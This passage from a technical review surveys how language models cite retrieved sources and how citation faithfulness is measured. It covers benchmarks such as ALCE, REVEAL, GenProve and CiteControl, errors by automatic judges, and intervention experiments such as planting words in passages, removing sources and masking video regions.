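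*KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovacs, Schmitt and Recski, 2025) describes a system that leaves the model even less to write. The system selects relevant sentences from a patient's notes, has a model draft a template for the answer, and fills the template with those sentences word for word. It scored 42.01% in a competition, ahead of the organisers' much larger baseline model. The quoted sentences do come from the notes, but the system can still choose the wrong ones or leave out a sentence that qualifies them.

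Some companies build exact quotation into their products. Anthropic (2025) introduced a citation feature for developers who use its Claude models, and its current documentation, *Citations*, lists the feature for all active models. The developer supplies the documents and switches the feature on. According to Anthropic, the system splits plain text and PDFs into sentences but does not further split documents that the developer has already divided into blocks. Claude writes each citation in a standard format, and software turns it into the quoted text and a location. The location is a range of characters in plain text, pages in a PDF, or blocks in a document the developer has divided. In Anthropic's sample output, the word "blue" has a citation to characters 20 to 36 of a short document, which contain the sentence "The sky is blue."

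Anthropic states that the feature will not cite documents or locations outside those supplied, and that in its own tests the feature had higher recall and precision than prompting. This guarantees that the cited passage exists, but not that it supports the claim. Citations can also be missing, so Anthropic advises developers who use the feature to extract data to check that every field has a value and at least one citation, since the interface guarantees neither.

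### Declining to answer on thin evidence

All these methods work badly when the search has found nothing suitable. *MedTrust-RAG* (Ning, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a way to report this. A verifier reads the retrieved medical documents and either writes reasoning with citations or states that the evidence is insufficient. If the evidence is insufficient, the verifier also describes what is missing, and the system adds that description to the query and searches again, for up to three rounds. For the kidney question, the verifier should report that no document covers a rate of 38, and the next search would look for one.

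If any of the three rounds succeeds, a generator answers from the verified reasoning alone; otherwise it answers from its own parameters. The user therefore gets an answer even when the system has refused internally. That makes sense for the multiple-choice exams in the experiments, where a blank earns no marks, but a doctor would need to see which answers had no verified evidence behind them.

The method averaged 64.1% accuracy on three medical exams with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 61.4% for the next best method, and 72.6% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 70.2%. Repeated searching accounted for part of the gain, since accuracy fell by 1.1 to 3.4 points without it.

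Models can also refuse too readily. Ning and colleagues trained the verifier on pairs of good and bad responses, and the bad ones included refusals to answer when the evidence was sufficient. On one exam, this lowered the rate of such refusals from 63.3% to 49.1%. If the system withheld its answer whenever the verifier refused, it would lose many answers that its documents could support.

### Effects on accuracy and length

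Citing can improve an answer by making the model commit to the evidence it has found. In one question from *REFACT*, the model must name the body of water near the birthplace of the footballer George Mills. The untrained model found that Mills was born in Deptford, on the River Thames, but kept exploring and wrongly switched to Deptford Creek. The trained model restated both facts, set aside a third about another river, and answered correctly. Across five sets of questions about long documents, the larger model's average answer score rose from 56.0 to 58.4, while its reasoning shrank from 1,177 tokens to 677.

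Making a model cite its sources can lower its accuracy. In MedCite's tests, asking for citations barely changed GPT-4o's accuracy but reduced UltraMedical's from 74.9% to 63.4%. Wang and colleagues suspect that UltraMedical handled the extra instructions poorly because it was trained only on short inputs. ReClaim averaged 33.7 for correctness, slightly below the 35.1 of an older ChatGPT model that cited whole passages. Xia and colleagues saw the same trade-off between citations and correctness in many of their experiments and consider it natural, because a claim based only on the quoted sentences can't use the model's other knowledge.

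Finer citations make the model's output longer but can reduce how much cited text a reader has to check. GenProve's reference answers contain about eight triples each, which the model has to generate along with the text. ReClaim's copied sentences also lengthen the output, but on one set of questions the cited text averaged 99 words per answer, compared with 536 when the model cited whole passages. Xia and colleagues expect the shorter citations to save readers time, although they measured the length of the cited text and not the time spent checking it.

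A separate verifier adds the most computation. SAFE processed about 48,000 tokens per question, more than two thirds of them in the verifier, because the answering model and the verifier both process the passages again at every step. Storing the results for unchanged text cut this by 89%, to about 5,300 tokens per question.

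## Benchmark tests of whether sources support the steps

ALCE, the benchmark that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2023, defines citation recall and citation precision, the scores given above for MedCite. Both depend on an entailment check that returns 1 if a passage implies a statement and 0 otherwise.

### The two formulas

ALCE treats each sentence of an answer as a statement. Let *s* be one statement, *C* the set of passages it cites, and φ(*P*, *s*) the result of checking whether a text *P* entails *s*.

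- **Recall:** a statement scores 1 if it has at least one citation and φ(all of *C* joined together, *s*) = 1. Otherwise it scores 0. The answer's recall is the average over its statements.
- **Precision:** a citation *c* scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and *c* is not irrelevant. It is irrelevant if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1, which means that *c* can't support the statement alone and the other passages can support it without *c*. The answer's precision is the average over its citations.

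The program that computes φ is TRUE, a language model with 11 billion parameters trained on pairs of texts labelled for entailment. Its output matched the judgements of Gao and colleagues' human raters 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. The raters could mark a citation as partial support, but TRUE returns only 0 or 1.

An answer can get high citation scores without being useful. When Gao and colleagues used the top search result as the answer and cited it as its own source, it got almost perfect citation scores. The ALCE benchmark therefore scores fluency and correctness as well. The copied passage scored poorly on fluency because it was far longer than a human answer, and a version cut to two sentences scored poorly on correctness because it left out too much.

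With ordinary prompting, the early 2023 ChatGPT model reached 73.6% recall and 72.5% precision on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. On ELI5, which consists mostly of "how" and "why" questions from Reddit, it reached only 51.1% recall and 50.0% precision.

### Scoring the kidney answer by hand

The kidney answer has four steps and three markers:

| Step | Marker | Does the source support the step? | Recall | Precision |
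|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The kidneys clear the drug | [1] | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Halving the dose was right in a trial below 30 | [2] | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 3. This patient's rate is 38 | None | No source cited | 0, or not counted | No marker to score |
| 4. So halve the dose | [2] | No | 0 | 0 |

Precision is 2/3. Recall is 2/4 if the patient's own data counts as a statement and 2/3 if it does not.

ALCE would count step 3 in its recall score, because Gao and colleagues observed that almost all sentences in model answers need a citation. Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*, considered this too strict for common knowledge and for phrases that only introduce what follows. Their rule excludes a statement from the recall score if it has no citation and the retrieved passages, taken together, do not entail it. Step 3 meets both conditions,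 so their rule would exclude it.

However, step 4 would also meet them if the model left off that step's citation marker. The table below shows the effect. It also includes the one-sentence version of the answer from the first section, which puts both facts and the conclusion before the markers [1][2].

| Version of the answer | Uncited steps without support | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
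| Four steps as written | Counted | 2/4 | 2/3 |
| Four steps as written | Left out | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| No marker on step 4 | Counted | 2/4 | 2/2 |
| No marker on step 4 | Left out | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| Everything in one sentence | Either | 0/1 | 0/2 |

The advice to halve the dose is the same in all five rows. In the fourth row, the answer gets full marks although its recommendation has no source. In the last row, it gets no marks although both sources support part of the sentence.

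A benchmark's precision score also depends on how it treats redundant citations. Suppose one sentence states both that the kidneys clear the drug and what the trial found, and cites Source 1, Source 2 and a second handbook that repeats Source 1. ALCE treats each handbook as irrelevant because the sentence is still supported without it, so precision is 1/3. Qian and colleagues count a citation as relevant if adding it to other cited passages that don't fully support the sentence completes the support. By that rule, all three citations are relevant.

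They scored the same answers under ALCE's rule and then under their own. For GPT-3.5, precision rose from 24.9% to 47.2% on ELI5 and from 51.9% to 67.6% on ASQA, while recall changed by less than two points. On a third set of questions, precision fell by a few points for several models.

A related problem affects citation markers inside a sentence. In an example from *ALiiCE* (2024), one passage supports a whole sentence and another supports only one of its two claims. ALCE's precision score treats the second passage as redundant, even though it is a reasonable citation for that claim.

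The largest differences in scores can come from how partial support is counted. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests how well verbatim quotes support models' clinical claims. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, Claude Opus 5's quotes fully supported 251 of its 645 cited claims and partially supported another 391. Its score is 38.9% if only full support counts and 99.5% if partial support also counts. GPT-5.4 scored 76.3% and 100% under the same two rules, so counting partial support shrinks the gap between the models from 37 points to 0.5.

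The same choice could decide the score for step 4. Source 2 contains one of the step's premises, so a judge might well rate the support as partial. If partial support counts as support, step 4 would pass, even though it is the only step that could harm the patient.

### Facts and inferences in REVEAL

An entailment check suits evidence steps better than inference steps, which are justified partly by the steps before them. Jacovi and colleagues therefore checked the two separately in REVEAL. They compared each factual step with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs and collected five annotations for nearly every answer.

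The models that wrote REVEAL's answers had more trouble with facts than with logic. Only 43.8% of the factual steps had full support, while annotators accepted 85% of the logical steps. Of the answers, 77.3% contained a step without full support and 18.5% contained a logical error.

Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 of the unsupported steps and found that 19 were false and 21 were correct. For 13 of the correct steps, the search had found a relevant paragraph, but a reader needed more knowledge or reasoning to connect it to the step. In one case, the reader had to know which teams play in Spain's La Liga. A low support score can therefore result from a poor search or a strict standard of support as well as from a poor answer.

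The automatic checkers had the opposite weakness. Jacovi and colleagues scored them by macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each possible verdict and then averages over the verdicts. TRUE, the program that ALCE uses, scored highest at deciding whether a paragraph supported a factual step, with 88.4, but scored 47.3 on logical steps. A program that marked every logical step correct would have scored about 44, because four fifths of them were correct. The best checker of logic, Google's PaLM 2, scored 77.6.

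TRUE is therefore reasonably good at judging steps 1 and 2 of the kidney answer but poor at judging whether step 4 follows from the earlier steps. Qian and colleagues also relied on it. Newer models may well be better at judging logic, but a citation score averaged over all of an answer's sentences still doesn't show which kind of step was difficult to judge.

Results on REVEAL also support checking an answer one step at a time. PaLM 2's macro-F1 was 61.9 when it judged each answer in a single decision, and 76.4 when a program combined its verdicts on the individual steps. For GPT-3, the figure rose from 35.6 to 71.9.

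### Quotation, compression and inference in GenProve

Wei and colleagues compared 14 language models and GenProve, the model they had trained for the task, on how well each traced its sentences to the sources. A triple counted as correct only if its document, sentence and relation all matched the reference. The F1 scores, out of 100, differ sharply by relation:

| Model | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
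|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 65.3 | 25.8 | 29.4 |
| GLM-4.5 | 58.4 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 50.8 | 10.9 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.7 | 7.7 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5 | 27.4 | 14.8 | 3.6 |

All 15 models did better on quotation than on inference. This fits the idea that models can more easily trace a sentence to a source with similar wording than to one they inferred it from.

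A triple with the wrong label gets no credit, so Gemini's score of 1.3 does not mean that almost all its inferences lacked support. The labels are also debatable, as the Henry VIII example above showed, and only GenProve was trained to assign them. Quotations make up about 63% of the labels in the test data, so a model that labelled nearly everything a quotation could do fairly well in the first column but would fail in the third. When Wei and colleagues ignored the sentence numbers and relations and checked only which documents GenProve cited, its overall F1 rose from 51.2 to 92.4. GenProve usually found the right document and lost most of its marks on the exact sentence and the relation.

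### More complex relations in CiteControl

*Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) introduces CiteControl, a benchmark of questions with known answers and known evidence documents. It uses neither entailment checks nor relation labels. The model receives about 20 documents, most of them distractors, and has to answer the question and cite its sources.

In one example, the question is when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Document 2 identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and document 4 reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. If a model gives a wrong date, the response itself is wrong, and no citation could fix it. Buchmann and Gurevych call it a citation failure if the model gives the right date but cites only document 4.

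To isolate such failures, they measured filtered recall. This is the share of the evidence documents that the model cites, calculated only for the questions it answered correctly. Only a limited number of citations count for each question, so a model can't gain by citing everything. They tested 18 models on four sets of questions:

| Model | One document states the answer | One document implies the answer | Chain of two to four documents | Two linked facts or two dated events |
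|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 87.0 | 93.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99.6 | 99.9 | 80.5 | 91.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.6 | 100 | 74.2 | 91.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6 | 99.3 | 54.3 | 61.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.4 | 44.6 | 14.1 | 8.6 |

The second column contains yes-or-no questions, so the answer never appears verbatim in the document. This made almost no difference except for the smallest models. Models had more trouble when the answer depended on several documents. Even GPT-5.2 missed about one in eight of the necessary documents in the chains when it had answered correctly.

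Models cited the document containing the final answer most often and the earlier documents in the chain less often. In the coup example, a reader would find the report of the coup but nothing to confirm that Kinshasa is the capital. Most models also did better on questions where they had to calculate the time between two events, and neither article contained the answer, than on questions where one of two documents stated it. Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that a document that explicitly states the answer biases the model towards citing that document alone.

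An inference step often combines several sources, but its citation may lead only to the document nearest the conclusion and omit the documents that supply the premises. The answers in CiteControl were only a few words long, though, and the study didn't test whether a model that writes out one step for each document would cite more completely.

### Whether the source exists

All these benchmarks supply the documents. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) instead gave GPT-5.5 the title, abstract and publication details of 1,000 scientific papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each. The model had no search access, so it had to produce the references from its parameters. It did the task once at low and once at high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much computation it spends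 before answering.

A program then searched four bibliographic databases for each reference. It marked a reference as verified if a record had a very similar title, a sufficiently similar author list and the same first-author surname.

| Result | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 78.3% | 84.8% |
| Possible match | 9.4% | 8.5% |
| No acceptable match | 12.4% | 6.8% |
| Bibliographic details agree with the selected record | 61.5% | 71.7% |

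More reasoning helped, but at high effort about 15% of the references were still unverified. These were not necessarily fabricated, because the databases may lack a real publication or the model may have garbled its title too badly for the program to match it. Mobini and colleagues state that a failed match doesn't prove that a publication doesn't exist. The matching also doesn't test whether a publication supports any particular claim.

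The rate also varied by subject. At low effort, it ranged from 53.3% in the weakest field to 85.6% in the strongest. Summaries of the model's reasoning were little help in telling good lists from bad ones. At high effort, the summaries mentioned uncertainty and checking more often, but within each effort setting, lists with more cautious summaries were not consistently more accurate.

When a model cites from memory, it writes the authors, title and year token by token, so it can combine plausible details into a reference to a publication that doesn't exist. In a retrieval system with numbered documents, the model only has to write a number, and a program can check that the number matches a document. The main remaining risk is that the document doesn't support the step.

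Agents that search the open web fall between these two cases because their links can be broken. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), the strongest agents' links worked more than 94% of the time and their sources were relevant more than 80% of the time, but their claims agreed with the cited sources only 39% to 77% of the time.

### Errors by the automatic judge

A support score depends on the judge as well as the model, except where the evidence is known in advance, as in CiteControl. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) had five automatic judges score the same cited answers from research agents. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% with the most lenient judge to about 18% with the strictest.

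They also tested the judges on 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages that people had labelled. The most lenient judge accepted 90% of the supported claims but caught only 54% of the unsupported ones. The strictest accepted only 25% of the supported claims but caught 97% of the unsupported ones. So neither end of the 3% to 18% range is a safe estimate of the true rate.

Readers can't simply correct the scores for these known errors, either. A judge that rejects 75% of supported claims should have rejected most of the agents' citations, but it rejected at most 18%. Its error rate must have been quite different on the agents' answers, perhaps because their wording was closer to the sources.

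The judges mostly agreed on which citations were good but often disagreed on which were bad. When one judge flagged citations as unsupported, another accepted between 60% and 80% of them. A developer who removed every flagged citation would therefore remove largely different ones depending on which judge they used.

Passages that are on topic but do not support the claim are especially hard to catch. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum of terms, cited to a calculus textbook. The textbook covers Taylor series, so the citation is relevant, but it defines them as infinite sums, which contradicts the claim. They planted such errors in a long report and compared the judgments of eight models with human-reviewed labels. When the models judged support, their F1 scores for recognising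 good citations ranged from 0.65 to 0.75. No model was statistically clearly the best, and the more expensive ones weren't reliably better.

Goo and colleagues measured how much harder these cases are. They set a threshold that caught 90% of unsupported citations when the wrong passages came from elsewhere in the same paper. The same threshold caught only 37% of the claims that people had labelled as unsupported, where the passage was on topic but did not establish the specific claim. Source 2 relates to step 4 in the same way, so a judge validated only on obvious mismatches may well accept that step.

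Judging models can also be more lenient than experts. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and a judging model agreed 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. In 85% of the disagreements, the model accepted a claim that the researchers did not. Agreement rose to 75% when the study excluded one system whose claims were hard to interpret, so unclear writing explains some of the disagreement.

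People also disagree about the labels, which limits how accurate any judge can appear. Jacovi and colleagues set aside 18% of REVEAL's answers because fewer than three of the five annotators agreed on the label for at least one step.

The judge's errors become more serious when a developer uses it to choose answers or train a model. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one that the automatic judge scored highest for citation recall. On ASQA, this raised recall from 75.3% to 83.9% by the judge's scores, but only from 74.7% to 79.3% by human scores. Nearly half of the apparent gain came from picking answers that the judge overrated.

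### Support without use of the source

Even a perfect judge of support would not show whether the model used the source. In Wallat and colleagues' example, the citation on "The capital of Germany is Berlin" would score 1 for both recall and precision whether the model took the fact from the document or from memory.

CiteControl does not distinguish between answers drawn from the documents and answers drawn from the model's memory. Buchmann and Gurevych expect a model to cite the relevant documents even if it already knows what they contain, because the purpose is to let a reader verify the answer. On questions that required a chain of documents, models cited better when their training data had probably contained the relevant information. Buchmann and Gurevych had thought such knowledge might worsen citations by making models rely less on the documents. On the two sets of single-document questions,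 the effect varied from model to model. A model can therefore get a high citation score even when it answers from memory.

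## Intervention experiments on whether the model used its cited source

To find out whether a document influenced an answer, researchers have to change the documents and run the model again.

### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues devised a test of whether a citation marker stays in place when someone adds irrelevant text elsewhere. It has three steps:

1. The model answers a question from several retrieved passages and cites them.
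2. The experimenter copies a few words from one cited statement and pastes them into a passage that the model did not cite for it.
3. The model answers again, and the experimenter checks whether the marker on that statement has moved to the altered passage.

The passage the model first cited usually stays in the input unchanged, so a model that had relied on it would have no obvious reason to cite another.

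In one example, Khan and Bhuyan asked a model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about the actor that mentions the role. Passage 4 was a plot summary of a Batman television episode that never mentioned Ledger or the film. They added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4 and ran the model again. The model gave the same answer but now cited passage 4.

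Wallat and colleagues ran the first study on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere built for answering from retrieved documents. They stored its weights at reduced precision so that it fitted on one graphics processor. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real user queries, and the model received five Wikipedia passages of about 100 tokens for each. The pasted statements were typically two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin". How often the marker moved depended on which passage received the words:

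| Passage that received the words | Model cited it for the statement |
|---|---|
| Judged relevant by the model, but not cited | 57% |
| Cited in the first answer for something else | 55% |
| Chosen at random | 12% |

In this result, 57% is the success rate of planting in the most favourable condition, though Wallat and colleagues summarise it as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. The 12% figure counts only trials in which the new answer repeated the original statement, which happened in 63% to 70% of trials across the three conditions. If the 57% was calculated the same way, counting all trials would lower it to between 36% and 40%.

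The set-up may also have made the citation markers more likely to move, because Cohere's prompt has the model write its answer without citations first and then write a version with them.

### A replication with a control

In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and on Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning. During that training, a program rewarded each agent when its final answer matched a reference answer. R-Search also earned rewards for steps in its search, but none of the rewards depended on the citations.

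Every model received the same five passages for each question and had to end each sentence with exactly one marker. Khan and Bhuyan always pasted the four consecutive words of the sentence that had the most letters. In the main variant, they added these words to a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited. They counted a success only if the matching sentence in the new answer cited that passage:

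| Model | Natural Questions | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.0% | 9.1% | 14.8% | 2.9% |
| Search-R1 | 12.8% | 13.4% | 13.8% | 4.1% |
| ReSearch | 14.1% | 7.5% | 13.6% | 3.6% |
| R-Search | 14.7% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 5.9% |

Natural Questions, HAGRID and QAMPARI use Wikipedia, while RAGTruth uses web text and has longer answers. Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which difference explains RAGTruth's lower rates. They say that roughly one in seven of the base model's citations on Wikipedia is unfaithful. That fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but on QAMPARI the rate is closer to one in eleven.

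The base model's 14.0% on Natural Questions is far below Command R+'s 57%. The studies differ in model, prompt, choice of words and counting rule, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these.

Training on correct answers brought no detectable improvement. Search-R1's rates differed from the base model's by −1.2 to +4.3 percentage points, and ReSearch's by −1.6 to +0.8. R-Search's rates were higher than the base model's on all four sets, but only its 3.0-point increase on RAGTruth was statistically significant.

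With these sample sizes, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points. The rates were only 9% to 15%, so training could have cut them by a third without the study reliably detecting it. On RAGTruth, the base rate was only 2.9%, which made a 7-point improvement impossible, but the larger number of sentences made smaller differences detectable. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a large benefit on the Wikipedia questions than against a modest one.

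Khan and Bhuyan's main addition was a control, in which they ran the model on the same input without the pasted words. Subtracting the control rate from the planted rate gives the effect of the words themselves:

effect = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | words absent).

For the main variant, the control rate is zero by design. Deleting the four words restores the original input, and the models always chose the most probable next token, so they would produce the same answer again. The experimenters had chosen the passage because the original answer did not cite it for that sentence.

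In another variant, Khan and Bhuyan pasted the words into a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence, and counted a success if the new answer cited that passage anywhere. Pasting the words lowered the base model's success rate by 10 to 21 points, from 100% in the control, which left the words out, to between 79% and 90%. The control rate was 100% because the experimenters had selected only passages that the answer already cited. Without the control, the result would have looked like very frequent post-rationalization.

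When they counted only markers on the sentence whose words they had planted, the effect was positive again, at 10.6 to 19.7 points, though only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues also looked for markers on the selected statement, so the 100% control does not directly overturn their 55%. But they report no runs without the planted words, so the size of the effect in their study is uncertain.

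### What a moved marker shows

The planting test changes the marker while the answer stays much the same, which limits what it can show about where the answer came from. In the Heath Ledger case, the model may have got the name of the actor who played the Joker from its training or from passage 1, and then chosen the marker by matching words. Passage 1 was available in both runs, so both explanations predict the same result.

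A moved marker is therefore better evidence of shallow matching than of reliance on memory. The random variant, in which Khan and Bhuyan replaced an uncited passage with one retrieved for a different question, supports this reading. In the control trials, the four models cited the foreign passage for the sentence in 17 of 7,625 cases. Pasting in four words raised the base model's rate by between 2.1 points on RAGTruth and 10.8 points on Natural Questions.

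A more charitable interpretation is that the model may only be obeying the instruction to answer from the passages. This is weaker in the Heath Ledger case, because the pasted fragment ends before naming a role and passage 1 states the whole fact. It is stronger where the four words contain most of the claim. Checking the flagged cases by hand could show how common each kind is, but Khan and Bhuyan did not do this.

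The rate also doesn't estimate how many citations are unfaithful in ordinary use, because the marker on Ledger's article may have been faithful until the experimenters altered another passage. A marker that stays in place may still come from word matching, if the original passage shares more words with the answer than the altered one does.

van Dort and Heuss found more direct evidence that the marker and the answer can come apart. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice on each question, once with a supporting document and once with an unrelated document of the same structure. They then copied internal activations (the numbers that a model computes while processing text) from one run into the other. This showed which parts of the model made it more likely to write an opening bracket instead of a full stop.

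The activations at the answer itself were not among the most decisive for citing, though they should matter a great deal if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it. When van Dort and Heuss strengthened the components that favoured citing, the model added more than 90% of the markers it had missed, and the correctness of its answers barely changed. When they weakened the components that citing depended on, the model dropped 9 of 13 spurious markers, and its answers became slightly less correct. These results suggest that the model's citations can change without its answers changing much.

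The finding that citations depend on names shared by the question and the document cannot fully explain the Heath Ledger case. The television summary already mentioned Batman and the Joker before words from the answer were planted in it, and the Qwen model did not cite it then. The planted words must have made the difference.

All of this evidence except the Command R+ study comes from models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Larger models may match sources more accurately, although Command R+ was much larger and moved its markers more often. Khan and Bhuyan always planted the words at the end of a passage, so a tendency to cite text in that position could have contributed to the effect.

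The search agents also had to work from fixed passages, although they were trained in a setting where they could search again. An agent that chooses its own passages might cite them better or worse. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, so the two models' rates are based on different sets of sentences.

### Removing or altering the source

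Taking away the cited document tests its influence on the answer more directly. *ProvenAI*, which earlier supplied the example of the two film directors, removes each of ten retrieved documents in turn and has a small Qwen model answer again. It scores the influence of a document as

φ = 0.8 × Δa + 0.2 × Δc,

where Δa is the change in the words of the answer and Δc is the change in the set of cited documents. Both range from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap.

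The score treats a rewording as a change even if the meaning stays the same. A document normally counts as influential if its score reaches the median for that question, so at least half of the documents qualify unless the scores are very low. This makes the seven influential but uncited documents in the film example less striking than they first appear. The full evaluation covered 7,405 questions but left out the removals, which would have needed eleven runs per question instead of one. *ProvenAI* therefore shows that citation and influence can differ but doesn't estimate how often they do.

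*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tests a model that forecasts events from news articles. The experimenters deleted one article at a time for 354 questions, which gave 1,303 comparisons. They measured how far the forecast moved and how much the written reasoning changed, after allowing for the variation between repeated runs on the same input. The two changes were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.215 (1 would mean that they rise and fall in the same order). An article could thus shift the forecast without a matching change in the explanation. But the experimenters measured changes in reasoning by word and character overlap, so paraphrases with the same meaning could also weaken the correlation.

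Other experiments remove the evidence itself and leave the rest of the passage in place. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, gave models the same question twice, once with the key information and once with a slightly altered text that lacked it. They wanted models to answer in the first case and decline in the second. Across 39 openly available models, most made more errors by answering without the evidence than by declining when they had it. These are average rates over four sets of questions:

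| Model | Answered without the evidence | Declined despite the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning first | 56.6% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, answering directly | 27.9% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.6% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.0% | 7.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 12.2% | 48.4% |

Some of the answers without evidence were correct, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to knowledge in the models' parameters. As in the Berlin example, a correct answer without the passage does not show that the model ignored the passage when it was present. The study did not test citations, but it shows that models often have another way to answer when a source does not provide the evidence.

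### Blacking out the evidence in video

Removal can also fail because the same evidence appears elsewhere. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy measured this effect in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (November 2026). They trained video models with two to three billion parameters to answer questions about videos in steps. Each step cites a few frames and a rectangular box within them, which serves the same purpose as a marker pointing to a passage.

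They first ran a model normally and recorded the boxes it cited, then blacked out those boxes and ran it again. For the control, they instead blacked out boxes of the same size at random positions on the same frames. In each case, they measured the share of correct answers that became wrong. They call the difference between the two shares the cite gap, and it indicates how much more the answers depend on the cited regions than on others.

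They used two sets of questions. CLEVRER has computer-generated scenes of colliding objects, with questions such as which collision caused another. NExT-QA has real videos, and one question is what a baby does as a dog walks away. The pooled results were:

| What the experimenters blacked out | Correct answers that became wrong | Same-sized boxes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Cited boxes, CLEVRER | 9.7% | 4.5% |
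| Cited boxes, NExT-QA | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| The named person or object on every frame, NExT-QA | 10.2% | 5.5% |

On CLEVRER, the answers depended on the cited boxes about twice as much as on other regions. On NExT-QA, the cited boxes made almost no difference to the answers, although they passed an automatic check of whether they showed what the step named. A reader who inspected the cited frames would probably have found most of them relevant.

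The last row helps explain why. A citation in NExT-QA covered about two of the sixteen frames the model received, but the person or object it named was visible on fourteen, so the model could still find it on another frame when the cited box was blacked out. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy can't tell whether this happened or the model never used the box. When the cited boxes were black, the models cited the same box again in only 14% to 17% of steps and usually moved to another box on the same frame, which is consistent with their looking elsewhere.

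The training data also made a small effect likely. The NExT-QA training examples attached the same cited steps to a correct answer and to a wrong one, so the steps did not determine which answer was right. In 92 of 100 sampled examples, the steps only located or described things in the video.

Even the clear result on CLEVRER does not show that the models reached their answers through the cited steps. Models that had learned to answer without writing any steps depended on the same regions about as much. The cited regions mattered because they contained the relevant objects, which a model could use whether or not it cited them.

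If three retrieved documents state that the kidneys clear a drug, deleting the cited one probably won't change the answer, even if the model had relied on it. A proper test would require deleting the statement from all three documents and comparing the result with deleting a similar amount of other text. If the model still wrote the claim, it could produce it from its parameters.

### When the source contradicts the model

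Medical research from the same year seems to point the other way. *Not All Citations Are Equal* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one that built ALCE) found that a model tends to follow retrieved text when it conflicts with what the model learned in training. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 questions from MedQA, a medical exam, and let it search. Language models then split its reasoning and the retrieved text into single facts. To find out what GPT-4.1 had learned in training, the researchers hid one part of each fact and had a model fill it in.

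| Situation | Follows the model's own knowledge | Follows the retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| The two agree | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| The two conflict | 0.16 | 0.56 |

The shares can add up to more than 1 because a fact can match both sources when they agree. When the two disagreed, GPT-4.1 followed the retrieved text more than three times as often as its own knowledge.

This preference could make its answers worse. On seven sets of harder questions, GPT-4.1 answered 68.1% correctly from its own knowledge and 64.2% correctly from search results. On easier questions, search results helped slightly.

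The planting test and the medical study are compatible because the medical study measures which information determines the content of the reasoning, while the planting test measures which passage the model cites. Planting introduces no disagreement about the facts, so the model doesn't have to choose between a passage and its memory.

A single model could behave in both ways. Suppose it has learned that the kidneys clear the drug, and Source 1 states the same thing. Its answer could come from what it learned or from Source 1. If someone changes Source 1 to state that the liver clears the drug, the model may well write "liver", which would show that it followed the source. If someone instead leaves Source 1 alone and pastes "the kidneys clear the drug" into Source 2, the model may keep its answer and cite Source 2.

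Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with these findings. Their altered passages omitted the answer instead of contradicting it, and models often answered anyway, sometimes from memory. A model can follow a source that contradicts its memory and still rely on memory when the source lacks the answer.

A citation is therefore most likely to be faithful when the source contradicts the model's previous knowledge and the answer agrees with the source, because the model is unlikely to have produced that answer from memory. When the source agrees with the model's previous knowledge, as it often does for well-known facts, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the source. So a doctor has more reason to think that a document shaped an unexpected claim than a familiar one, although the document may also have misled the model.

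The medical conflict test covered one model, which is no longer current, and relied on language models to decide which facts conflicted and which source the reasoning followed. No one in the medical work altered a source to see whether the answer changed.

Gao and colleagues ran a removal experiment in their medical study, with seven models and 100 questions. They sampled each question 20 times and selected the half of the sources that appeared most often in correct answers. All seven models did better with only the selected sources than with every source. GPT-4.1's accuracy, for example, was 47.7% with every source, 48.6% with only the selected ones and 45.5% with the selected ones removed.

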